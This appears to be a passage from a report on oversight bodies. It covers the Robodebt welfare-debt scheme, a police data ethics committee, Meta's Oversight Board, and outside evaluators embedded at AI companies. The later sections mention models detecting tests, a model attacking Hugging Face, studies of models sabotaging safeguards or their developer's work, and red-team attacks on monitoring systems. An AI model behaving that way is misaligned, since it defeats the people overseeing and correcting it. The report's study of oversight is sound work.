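The team's evidence is strongest on auditing. They did not watch agents continuously, so Ryo's graph shows what a monitor might look for but doesn't show whether someone could spot it while an agent was working. The laboratory was also unusually well suited to oversight because it had experts whose job was to find the agent's mistakes, and caseworkers with other duties would probably find fewer.

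### Another hand

Better checking won't help if nobody can answer for what it finds. To build their framework of such situations, Nguyen and colleagues searched one database for AI papers that used words such as "unaccountable". They got 472 results and analysed 15 papers. They found seven themes in the first two papers and expanded these to 19 themes in nine categories.

The researchers then reread 27 interviews from their earlier project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven had legal ones, and seven worked on AI's social side. The interviews added no new categories, but they changed the themes, bringing the final list to 20. One theme, that people who build AI often don't know which professional standards apply to them, came only from the interviews. The papers contained 27 passages about leaders who present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern,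 but the interviews contained only four. Practitioners may rarely hear this argument, or they may believe it and so not think to mention it.

Nguyen and colleagues did not study oversight bodies, but their categories suggest what a new one could change and where it might do harm.

| Category | Meaning | What a new body could do | How it could make things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across people and firms | Name one owner for each task in the office | Become one more group to point at |
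| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can punish a machine | Get a person or firm to accept liability | Take blame that others deserve |
| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear, or staff don't know them | Teach staff the existing rules | Issue yet more rules |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace its cause | Refuse systems without usable records | Scatter the records further |
| Moral incapacity | A machine can't understand blame | Remind people of this | Talk about the system as if it were a colleague |
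| Temporal rationalisation | Systems outpace review, and knowledge fades over time | Slow the system down and keep good records | Rely on old approvals |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame or defer to the machine | Give responsible staff real authority | Give managers an approval to hide behind |
| Ideological rationalisation | Leaders claim that nobody can control AI | Challenge the claim | Lend it expert support |
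| Economic-driven prioritisation | Speed and savings come first | Block a launch, if it has a veto | Make a rushed launch look respectable |

An oversight body has the best chance of removing confusion inside its own organisation. Nguyen and colleagues think clear roles and good tracking can resolve that confusion with existing methods. Changing other conditions, such as commercial pressure or a supplier's power to disclaim liability, would require new laws or incentives. No arrangement can make software capable of remorse, so people can only move responsibility elsewhere or limit where they use the system. Sienknecht's proxy responsibility moves responsibility to a person but does not make the machine accountable.

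Adding another party is riskier than the first row suggests, because the categories affect one another. Nguyen and colleagues found passages describing how a larger network of people and firms makes outcomes harder to trace and blame easier to pass on. If the benefits office sets up a committee to approve its system but leaves the manager in charge of workloads and the supplier in charge of updates, the committee can add to the existing excuses for a wrongful refusal. The manager can cite the approval, the committee can say it never saw the latest update, and the supplier can say it met the committee's conditions.

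To avoid this, the new body should take over tasks or decide who is responsible for them. Its members also need enough authority to avoid what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, where someone is formally responsible but can't intervene. The hospital committees that asked for better paperwork but rarely refused a tool may be close to that position.

### Language, training and structure

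Sienknecht expects an oversight body to help people with different system logics understand one another, partly through integrators. There is good evidence that misunderstandings occur, such as the radiologist's mistake about the CE mark, but less evidence that a shared vocabulary changes what people do.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tried to create one at a start-up that makes AI tools for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. They turned the AI Act into 14 requirements, explained them to the development team in a workshop and asked the team how to meet them. The developers welcomed requirements that helped users or improved their own work, but saw those meant mainly for outside verification as box-ticking. People can evidently understand a rule without seeing its point, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest explaining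 whom each requirement protects. A case like the hostel refusals might do that better than the text of the law. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been politer about the exercise than with a stranger, although an outside researcher helped to run it.

Hospital staff wanted more training, and several hoped it would stop people from relying blindly on AI. But in the studies that Gagua and colleagues reviewed, some training had the opposite effect. Skitka's students benefited most from a lesson on typical errors, so an oversight body should probably teach caseworkers how their own system fails and then test them, instead of buying a general course on AI.

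The studies agree most strongly that people needed time and authority to act on what they found, whether they worked in a hospital, a public agency or a laboratory. But this agreement comes largely from people describing their own work, and overworked staff have a reason to say they need more time. Researchers often found interviewees through personal contacts or earlier interviewees, so people who care about governance are probably over-represented. None of these studies counted harmful errors before and after an organisation created an oversight body, or compared similar organisations with and without one.

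Interviewees may also recommend what their own organisations lack. Hospital staff, who often relied on local volunteers, tended to want more central guidance and monitoring. The German officials already had powerful separate units and preferred teams that worked inside projects. Both groups could be right about their own organisations. A city oversight body with nobody inside the benefits office should probably recruit a caseworker and reduce her caseload. If a few keen caseworkers already do all the checking, they may need a central body that can stop the system when they find a fault.

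## The Robodebt case

Several Australian bodies had the knowledge or the power to stop Robodebt, an unlawful welfare-debt scheme, but for years none did. The scheme began with pilots in 2015, went online nationally in September 2016 and claimed money from hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reconstructed what officials knew and when.

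The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits law and policy.

### How averaging created debts

The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how Robodebt calculated debts. Software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income a person had declared to Human Services. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the fortnights of the employment period. If the averaged income in any fortnight was too high for the benefit paid, the software recorded a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

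Robodebt used fixed rules and no machine learning. In GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel calls the scheme ordinary human decision-making "applied at scale".

Suppose a student earns 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no other income. Under a simplified benefit rule, she gets $500 a fortnight if she earns nothing, and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She was therefore entitled to the full $6,500 she received, and owes nothing. But the software averages her $13,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned $500 in each fortnight on benefits, which would have cut each payment by $200. It records a debt of 13 × $200, or $2,600, and the penalty raises this to $2,860.

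Averaging would have worked if she had earned $500 every fortnight. It would also have worked if her employer had given the exact dates of her job, because the software would have spread her pay over only those 13 fortnights. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated manually. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were or how many averaged debts were too low, but it is a terrible result for a method of proving what someone owes.

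Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have expected the software to average most people's income. By late January 2017, it had averaged the income of 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

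In effect, the department made each recipient the human overseer of its software. Recipients had to find evidence up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online.

### Five checks

| Check | What it knew | What it could do | When it acted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
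| Social Services lawyers | The plan to average income | Advise | Late 2014 | Officials removed averaging from the written proposal |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Complaints, and misleading answers from officials | Demand documents, refer legal questions, publish findings | January to April 2017 | Gave ministers a report to defend the scheme with |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | The facts of one person's debt | Cancel that debt | From 2016 | Helped individuals while the scheme continued |
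| Federal Court | Two people's debts and the case against averaging | Declare what the law allowed | 2019 | Led the government to stop raising debts from averaging alone |
| Royal Commission | More than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses | Compel evidence, recommend reforms, refer people for investigation | Reported in July 2023 | Exposed the failures after the scheme had ended |

Lawyers at Social Services were the first to warn that averaging might be inconsistent with benefits law, which depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In January 2015 a colleague passed similar advice to Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the department, who later agreed that the advice was "unequivocal".

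The proposal still went ahead. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a briefing that mentioned the need for new legislation. By early March, the draft for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. The version that reached ministers also did not mention averaging and said the department would not change how it assessed income. In early 2017 another in-house lawyer wrote that the department could use averaging as a "last resort", without citing any law or court decision.

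The Ombudsman had much stronger powers than the lawyers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recounts that his office opened an investigation on 10 January 2017 after many complaints and asked for documents, including legal advice. Social Services sent the supportive new advice but held back the 2014 warning. Government News' *DSS public servants involved in deception of ombudsman* reports that the Royal Commission held Wilson responsible for that decision. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, officials provided it and said that Human Services had since changed the process so that people could correct the tax data, although this had always been part of the plan.

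Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, still had doubts. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that he testified he should have referred the department to a tribunal because of those doubts. His draft report raised questions about the scheme's legality, but the final version, which Human Services staff helped shape, left them out. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Officials had misled the Ombudsman, but he already knew enough to tell the public that the scheme's legality was unresolved.

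The tribunal could cancel a debt but had no power to cancel the scheme. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes a case from March 2017 heard by Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member. Carney asked the department to justify its use of averaged tax data and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions that did not answer two of his questions, and none of its representatives attended. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt.

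Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. The department cited this disagreement as a reason to continue. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level. It usually published them at the next level, but recipients who won had no reason to appeal, so the department could keep its defeats private by not appealing either. In May 2018 an official advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Even officials inside the department were slow to learn of rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted never reading an important 2017 ruling against the scheme.

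In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department never had it finalised and did not act on it.

Litigation changed the government's position. In 2019 two recipients, Masterton and Amato, brought cases in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case without a ruling, but it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. In September he advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. The government agreed to settle Amato's case, with a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November, nearly five years after the first legal warning, a minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts from tax data alone.

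### Who answered for the scheme

After Robodebt, the Australian government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It had expected the budget package that included the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years.

On top of refunding money that people should never have lost, the government agreed to pay $112 million in compensation when it settled a class action in November 2020. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the people bringing the class action had not seen. According to the timeline on North Coast Voices, recipients appealed against the settlement in September 2024 to claim that officials had knowingly misused their powers, known as misfeasance. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, and BTW Media reports that the Federal Court has approved this second settlement.

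All this money came from the public, including taxpayers who had received false debts. Consequences for individuals came more slowly and were much smaller. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026.

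The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four did not engage in corrupt conduct. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, they included Morrison, whom the Royal Commission had referred for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled.

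The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Courts can't use key admissions from its investigation in a criminal case. Australians learned more about what happened, but it became harder to punish anyone for it. This trade-off is common in public inquiries, where the law lets investigators compel answers partly because it limits how prosecutors can use them.

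A minister or official who is cleared of corruption may still have failed to do their job properly, for example by not asking an obvious question. The anti-corruption commission also looked only at particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018.

### Whether responsibility failed to arise

So far, this looks like a story about people who escaped responsibility. Another possibility is that much of the responsibility never arose. An organisation might distribute control, knowledge and freedom, the three usual conditions for responsibility, so widely that nobody has all three. Four features of Robodebt seem to fit this description:

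1. Divided knowledge. Human Services designed the scheme, Social Services understood the law, and Human Services was reluctant to share information.
2. Missing words. As the proposal moved towards Cabinet, it lost its references to averaging, so the people with the power to reject it could not see what they were approving.
3. Borrowed assurance. Ministers relied on the Ombudsman, whose office had relied on explanations from the departments it was investigating.
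4. Unfinished business. Social Services left the Clayton Utz opinion as a draft, and the government never took delivery of a critical report from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. Officials could therefore avoid formally deciding whether to continue.

The history in *Not my debt* makes this more plausible. For about 30 years, officials had extended welfare compliance programmes a little at a time, because Human Services had few other ways to meet annual demands for savings. An official in 2014 could have seen averaging as another small extension.

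But the argument has to fit what investigators found about particular people.

| People | Knowledge | Control | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withnell | Said he understood Social Services' legal objection at all times | Was central to the wording of the Cabinet proposal | Under pressure to find savings, but senior enough to object |
| Wilson | Had read clear advice against the scheme | Decided which advice the Ombudsman would see | Could have sent what he asked for |
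| Jayson Ryman and a Mr Britton, who worked on the idea at Human Services | Saw the objection but misunderstood the law | Helped to draft the proposal, with others above them | Under pressure to pursue more debts |
| Cabinet members who had not worked on the plan | Saw a proposal that omitted averaging | Could reject it | Free to refuse, but had little reason to |

Withnell and Wilson seem to meet all three conditions, at least for the deception. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. Someone who knew why the words were missing can't use their absence as an excuse. Pressure is also a weak excuse, because other officials at Social Services objected in writing.

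The argument works better for the last two rows. The Royal Commission could not conclude that Ryman or Britton meant to mislead anyone, and it found that Cabinet members who didn't know the proposal's history were likely to have been misled. These people may not have been responsible, or may have been only slightly responsible. But that is partly because someone else withheld information, and that person can be responsible for the gap.

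There is still a mismatch of the kind Da Silva describes. The corruption findings are about misleading colleagues in 2015 and misleading an investigator in 2017. They don't make either official personally answerable for false debts against hundreds of thousands of people, and it would probably be unfair if they did, because many others designed, approved, ran and defended the scheme. The state as an organisation is the best candidate for the rest of the blame, since the relevant knowledge was somewhere in its offices throughout.

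### Why correct advice was not enough

Robodebt suggests that an oversight body needs more than expertise. The Social Services lawyers had the expertise, worked close to the decision and gave their warning before launch. They were in roughly the position of Sienknecht's proposed advisory body, yet officials left their warning out of the proposal that went to Cabinet. To prevent this, the Royal Commission recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should accompany it to Cabinet. An AI oversight body could ask for the same right, so that decision-makers see its objections in its own words.

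Prior approval would not have been enough either, since Cabinet approved the scheme in advance on the basis of a misleading proposal. Green's version of institutional review might have done better because it requires agencies to publish their justification. Outsiders understood the problem quickly once they could see the results. In December 2016, three months after the online launch, the Australian Council of Social Service explained the averaging error in a letter to the minister.

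Nobody had the job of noticing that tribunal members kept rejecting the same method. The Administrative Review Council, which monitored the whole system of administrative law, could have noticed, but the government cut its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

Parliament has since replaced the tribunal and revived the council. The new tribunal must publish important decisions and report systemic problems to ministers, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou, its president, is confident that these changes, had they been in place, would have led to action by March 2017. But he has an obvious interest in the new tribunal's success, and a department could still try to avoid a ruling by dropping each disputed debt, as Human Services did with Masterton. Carney (2026) argues in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that the law now handles individual complaints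 well but still does not deal adequately with systemic harm. *Not my debt* also argues that better legal processes and oversight are not enough while departments have to keep finding savings to pay for new spending.

Robodebt alone can't settle this disagreement. Investigators studied it because its checks failed, and there is no comparable record of schemes that were quietly dropped after legal advice. The case shows how an oversight body can fail even when it has good information or strong powers, but not how often this happens.

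The Robodebt case also can't show how the same bodies would handle a learning system. Anyone could reproduce Robodebt's error with a payslip and a calculator, so its designers could not use opacity as an excuse. The lawyers objected to a method they could describe in one sentence. With a neural network, they might not have had such a clear method to object to, and officials who claimed not to understand the problem might have been telling the truth.

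A learning system's errors might also be harder to remedy. Because the scheme applied one rule to everyone, a court declaration in one person's case undermined hundreds of thousands of debts. A learning system can make mistakes for different reasons in different cases, and its supplier may change the system between cases. A court could find one decision unlawful, and the next claimant might still have to prove that hers was wrong for the same reason.

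## Oversight bodies in operation

Three kinds of working body show oversight in ordinary use, so they offer a broader record than Robodebt. West Midlands Police, one of England's largest forces, has taken advice from a data ethics committee since 2019. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets an Oversight Board overrule some of its decisions about posts. In autumn 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices.

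An oversight body can produce better information, change what the organisation does, or establish who is accountable for a harm, but success at one doesn't guarantee the others. An evaluator might discover that a model is more dangerous than its developer admitted, and the developer might release it anyway. A police force might drop a bad tool on a committee's advice without anyone being held accountable for the money spent on it.

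| | West Midlands committee | Meta's Oversight Board | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise on the force's data projects | Rule on individual posts and advise on policy | Assess agreed risks and safeguards |
| Membership | Outside experts in law, computing, ethics and other fields | Lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians | Staff of research groups and a consultancy |
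| Access to evidence | Papers and presentations from the force | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Internal models, records and some staff |
| Power to stop a system | None | Can reverse a decision on a post but can't switch off the software behind it | None |
| Right to publish | Publishes its advice and minutes | Publishes its decisions and recommendations | Usually publishes reports, after company redactions |
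| Who answers after harm | The chief constable | Meta | The AI company |

All three are therefore weaker than the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which can refuse a surveillance technology before the police start using it.

### The West Midlands data ethics committee

The force set up the committee with the region's police and crime commissioner, the elected official who holds the chief constable to account. Analysts from the force's data laboratory present their projects, and members question them. The committee can support a project, ask for changes or more information, or advise against it. The chief constable makes the final decision. The committee is similar to the advisory body that Sienknecht proposes for the military, except that the committee gives its advice in public.

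The committee's advice and the outcome coincided most clearly in the case of a tool called Most Serious Violence. The tool, part of a national programme funded by the Home Office and led by West Midlands Police, was supposed to predict who would commit their first violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. In 2020 the developers disclosed a coding error in the training data. Wired, citing the committee's papers, reported that accuracy fell from as much as 75% to below 20% after they corrected the error. The committee refused to support the project in that form, and the police stopped developing it.

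The committee can't take all the credit, because the developers had found the error themselves and might have abandoned such an inaccurate tool anyway. But the committee did make them report the figures to people outside the project, who then published them, whereas most failed government software projects end with much less publicity.

There seems to be no published count of how often the force has followed the committee's advice. A count would be hard to interpret because much of the advice is conditional. In 2019, for instance, members asked for more information about a model that scored known offenders by their risk of causing serious harm. The analysts could follow that advice by explaining the model at greater length, without changing it. Some of the closest research on the committee comes from Marion Oswald, a law professor who has chaired it, and her colleagues, who know its discussions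 well but are not outside judges of its success.

The committee can also examine only what reaches it. In late 2025 the force advised keeping supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match in Birmingham. Its evidence included an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first denied that AI was the source, then admitted that the false match came from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. He retired in January 2026, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him because of wider failings in the force's evidence.

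A committee that reviews formal projects was unlikely to catch this, since an officer can use a chatbot without submitting a proposal. British councils have the same problem with staff who secretly use ChatGPT. Parliament, the police inspectorate and the home secretary, rather than the committee, made somebody answer for the mistake. Having one clearly identifiable person at the top of the ordinary chain of command did more to settle who was responsible than expert advice could have.

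### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has been deciding cases since 2020. Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can ask the Board to review their case, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta must follow the Board's decision on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies and systems. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but may reject them.

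Software makes many of the decisions that users complain about. In October 2020, Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of the photographs showed nipples, although the rules allowed them in this context. Meta restored the post after the Board chose the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway and recommended that Meta improve how its software recognises text in images, which Meta did. In about a month in 2023, the improved software sent human reviewers thousands of posts that it would previously have removed.

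This is the best-documented change to an automated system from any of the three bodies. It came from a recommendation that Meta was free to ignore. The binding decision could have restored only one post, which was already back online.

A single complaint can show an oversight body a fault that affects many people, as it did in a 2022 case from Colombia. A reviewer at Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed copies of it wherever users posted them. Of these users, 215 appealed and 98% won, but Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. The successful appeals were strong evidence of a fault, but nobody was using them to find it, much as nobody at Australia's welfare departments acted on the tribunal's repeated rulings. A city could avoid this by requiring a review whenever applicants win an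 unusually high share of appeals against the same kind of refusal.

The Board can hear only a tiny fraction of complaints. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and published around a dozen full decisions, roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. It tries to choose cases that raise wider problems, so a user whose post is removed for a routine reason will almost certainly never get a hearing. The Board also can't order Meta to retrain a classifier or change how the software ranks posts.

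By late 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta had implemented about three-quarters of them in full or in part, or was making progress on them. The Board separates changes that published information demonstrates from changes that Meta only reports, and more oversight bodies should do the same. The three-quarters figure combines both kinds, so it seems less reliable than a single number suggests.

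Meta can also make its largest decisions without consulting the Oversight Board. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The Board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. Decisions like these don't lower the implementation rate for the Board's recommendations, because the Board has made no recommendation for Meta to reject.

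### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

Outside groups used to test an AI model mainly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model may cause serious harm while the company's own staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitors and procedures. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo points to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before there was a final version to test.

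In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

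Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can look at the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. The public has to trust the evaluators about whatever the company redacts.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes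 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can read models' unedited reasoning and many records of past training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

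Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public could read a reassuring report about released models while OpenAI has a serious problem with an unreleased one. The full findings, including those on internal models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is supposed to be independent of the company's management. That committee is in a much better position than the evaluators to demand changes.

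Another difficulty is that Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI staff tell it. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an evaluator who misunderstands a casual remark. But if an engineer admits that a monitor rarely works, Apollo needs her employer's confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish that. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can at least say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

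NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group. Evaluators can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, and they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

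An outsider who can read everything is a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access before anyone had worked out these details, and most employees would struggle to do their jobs without being able to read Slack.

### What the evaluators have found

The first major result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They began two months before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, so the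 assessment only partly tests that arrangement.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, was due to AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and say which important evidence was missing, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers can therefore tell roughly how much evidence was redacted but can't check it themselves.

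The assessment still produced better information. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of Anthropic's report expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

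METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This threshold matters because companies promise extra precautions when models reach certain levels of ability. An outsider without access to the private report would have had little basis for disagreeing.

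There is less evidence that evaluators change what companies do. The best documented changes are to Anthropic's risk reports. In a first review, published in October 2025, METR (2025) asked for more evidence, and both Anthropic's report and the review were revised several times. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and expected the public version to change in response. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and again expected a revision.

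These changes are worthwhile, but they affect the argument for a decision rather than the decision itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks by the time of the March review. METR worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident without those weeks of use, in which no major incident had occurred. That evidence was not available when the model was released.

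No published assessment seems to document an embedded evaluator delaying a model or stopping a training run. OpenAI says that earlier outside testing influenced its deployment decisions, but this is the company's own account of its conduct. METR staff, joined at OpenAI by a researcher from another group, spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems at each company and found new vulnerabilities at both. Someone would have to repeat the attacks to learn whether the companies fixed the vulnerabilities properly.

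Anthropic states in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" and that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify. This division seems right. An evaluator who misses a fault may owe an explanation, as Kiener's account of answerability implies, but it would be unfair to blame her for a model she had no power to stop.

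The record of an assessment may still help settle responsibility later. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If harm followed from something OpenAI had refused to show, the company could hardly claim that nobody had thought to look. The duty member's notes in the warning-system example remove an excuse in the same way.

### Dependence on the organisation

All of these bodies need cooperation from the organisations they examine, and critics doubt that a body in that position can be a serious check. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that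 METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR answers the first charge mostly with disclosure. It says it is funded by donations, reduces conflicts of interest where it can and reports those that remain. Anthropic did not pay for the October assessment, though it supplied free use of its models. This should reduce the temptation to please a client, but METR may still want to stay on good terms with friends, or with a company that could refuse access next time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's relationships with the companies shaped the process. Companies had a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without an announcement. Readers of such a report can't tell whether any company did.

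The criticism about staffing is also fair. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. That was enough to answer one well-chosen question about acceleration, but it would not be nearly enough to monitor everything a large AI company trains and uses. METR will need many more people, even with the $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026.

Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't make its supervisors leave. The comparison will hold only if a law gives evaluators the right to enter and stay.

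Anthropic's other evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, which is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet. It is good that Anthropic acknowledges this, but a company with that much to spend could presumably help set up a pool.

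Meta addressed this problem by putting the Oversight Board's money into an irrevocable trust. This makes it hard for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling, although the trust will eventually need more money. The West Midlands committee depends on the force and the commissioner who created it. It is protected because its members have other jobs and publish their advice, so the force would be expected to explain itself if it abolished the committee after a critical report.

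### Selective referral and false reassurance

An organisation can undermine an oversight body without corrupting it, by choosing what the body sees. The Oversight Board is the best protected against this because users can bring it cases that Meta would prefer to avoid, but it still depends on Meta for facts. In 2021 it asked Meta about cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Meta said the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then revealed that it covered millions of users, and the Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming.

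The evaluators' answer is to publish the limits of their own work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A police committee could similarly publish a register of every AI tool the force uses, including chatbots, and mark those it has never reviewed, which would show the gaps in its oversight better than publishing more minutes.

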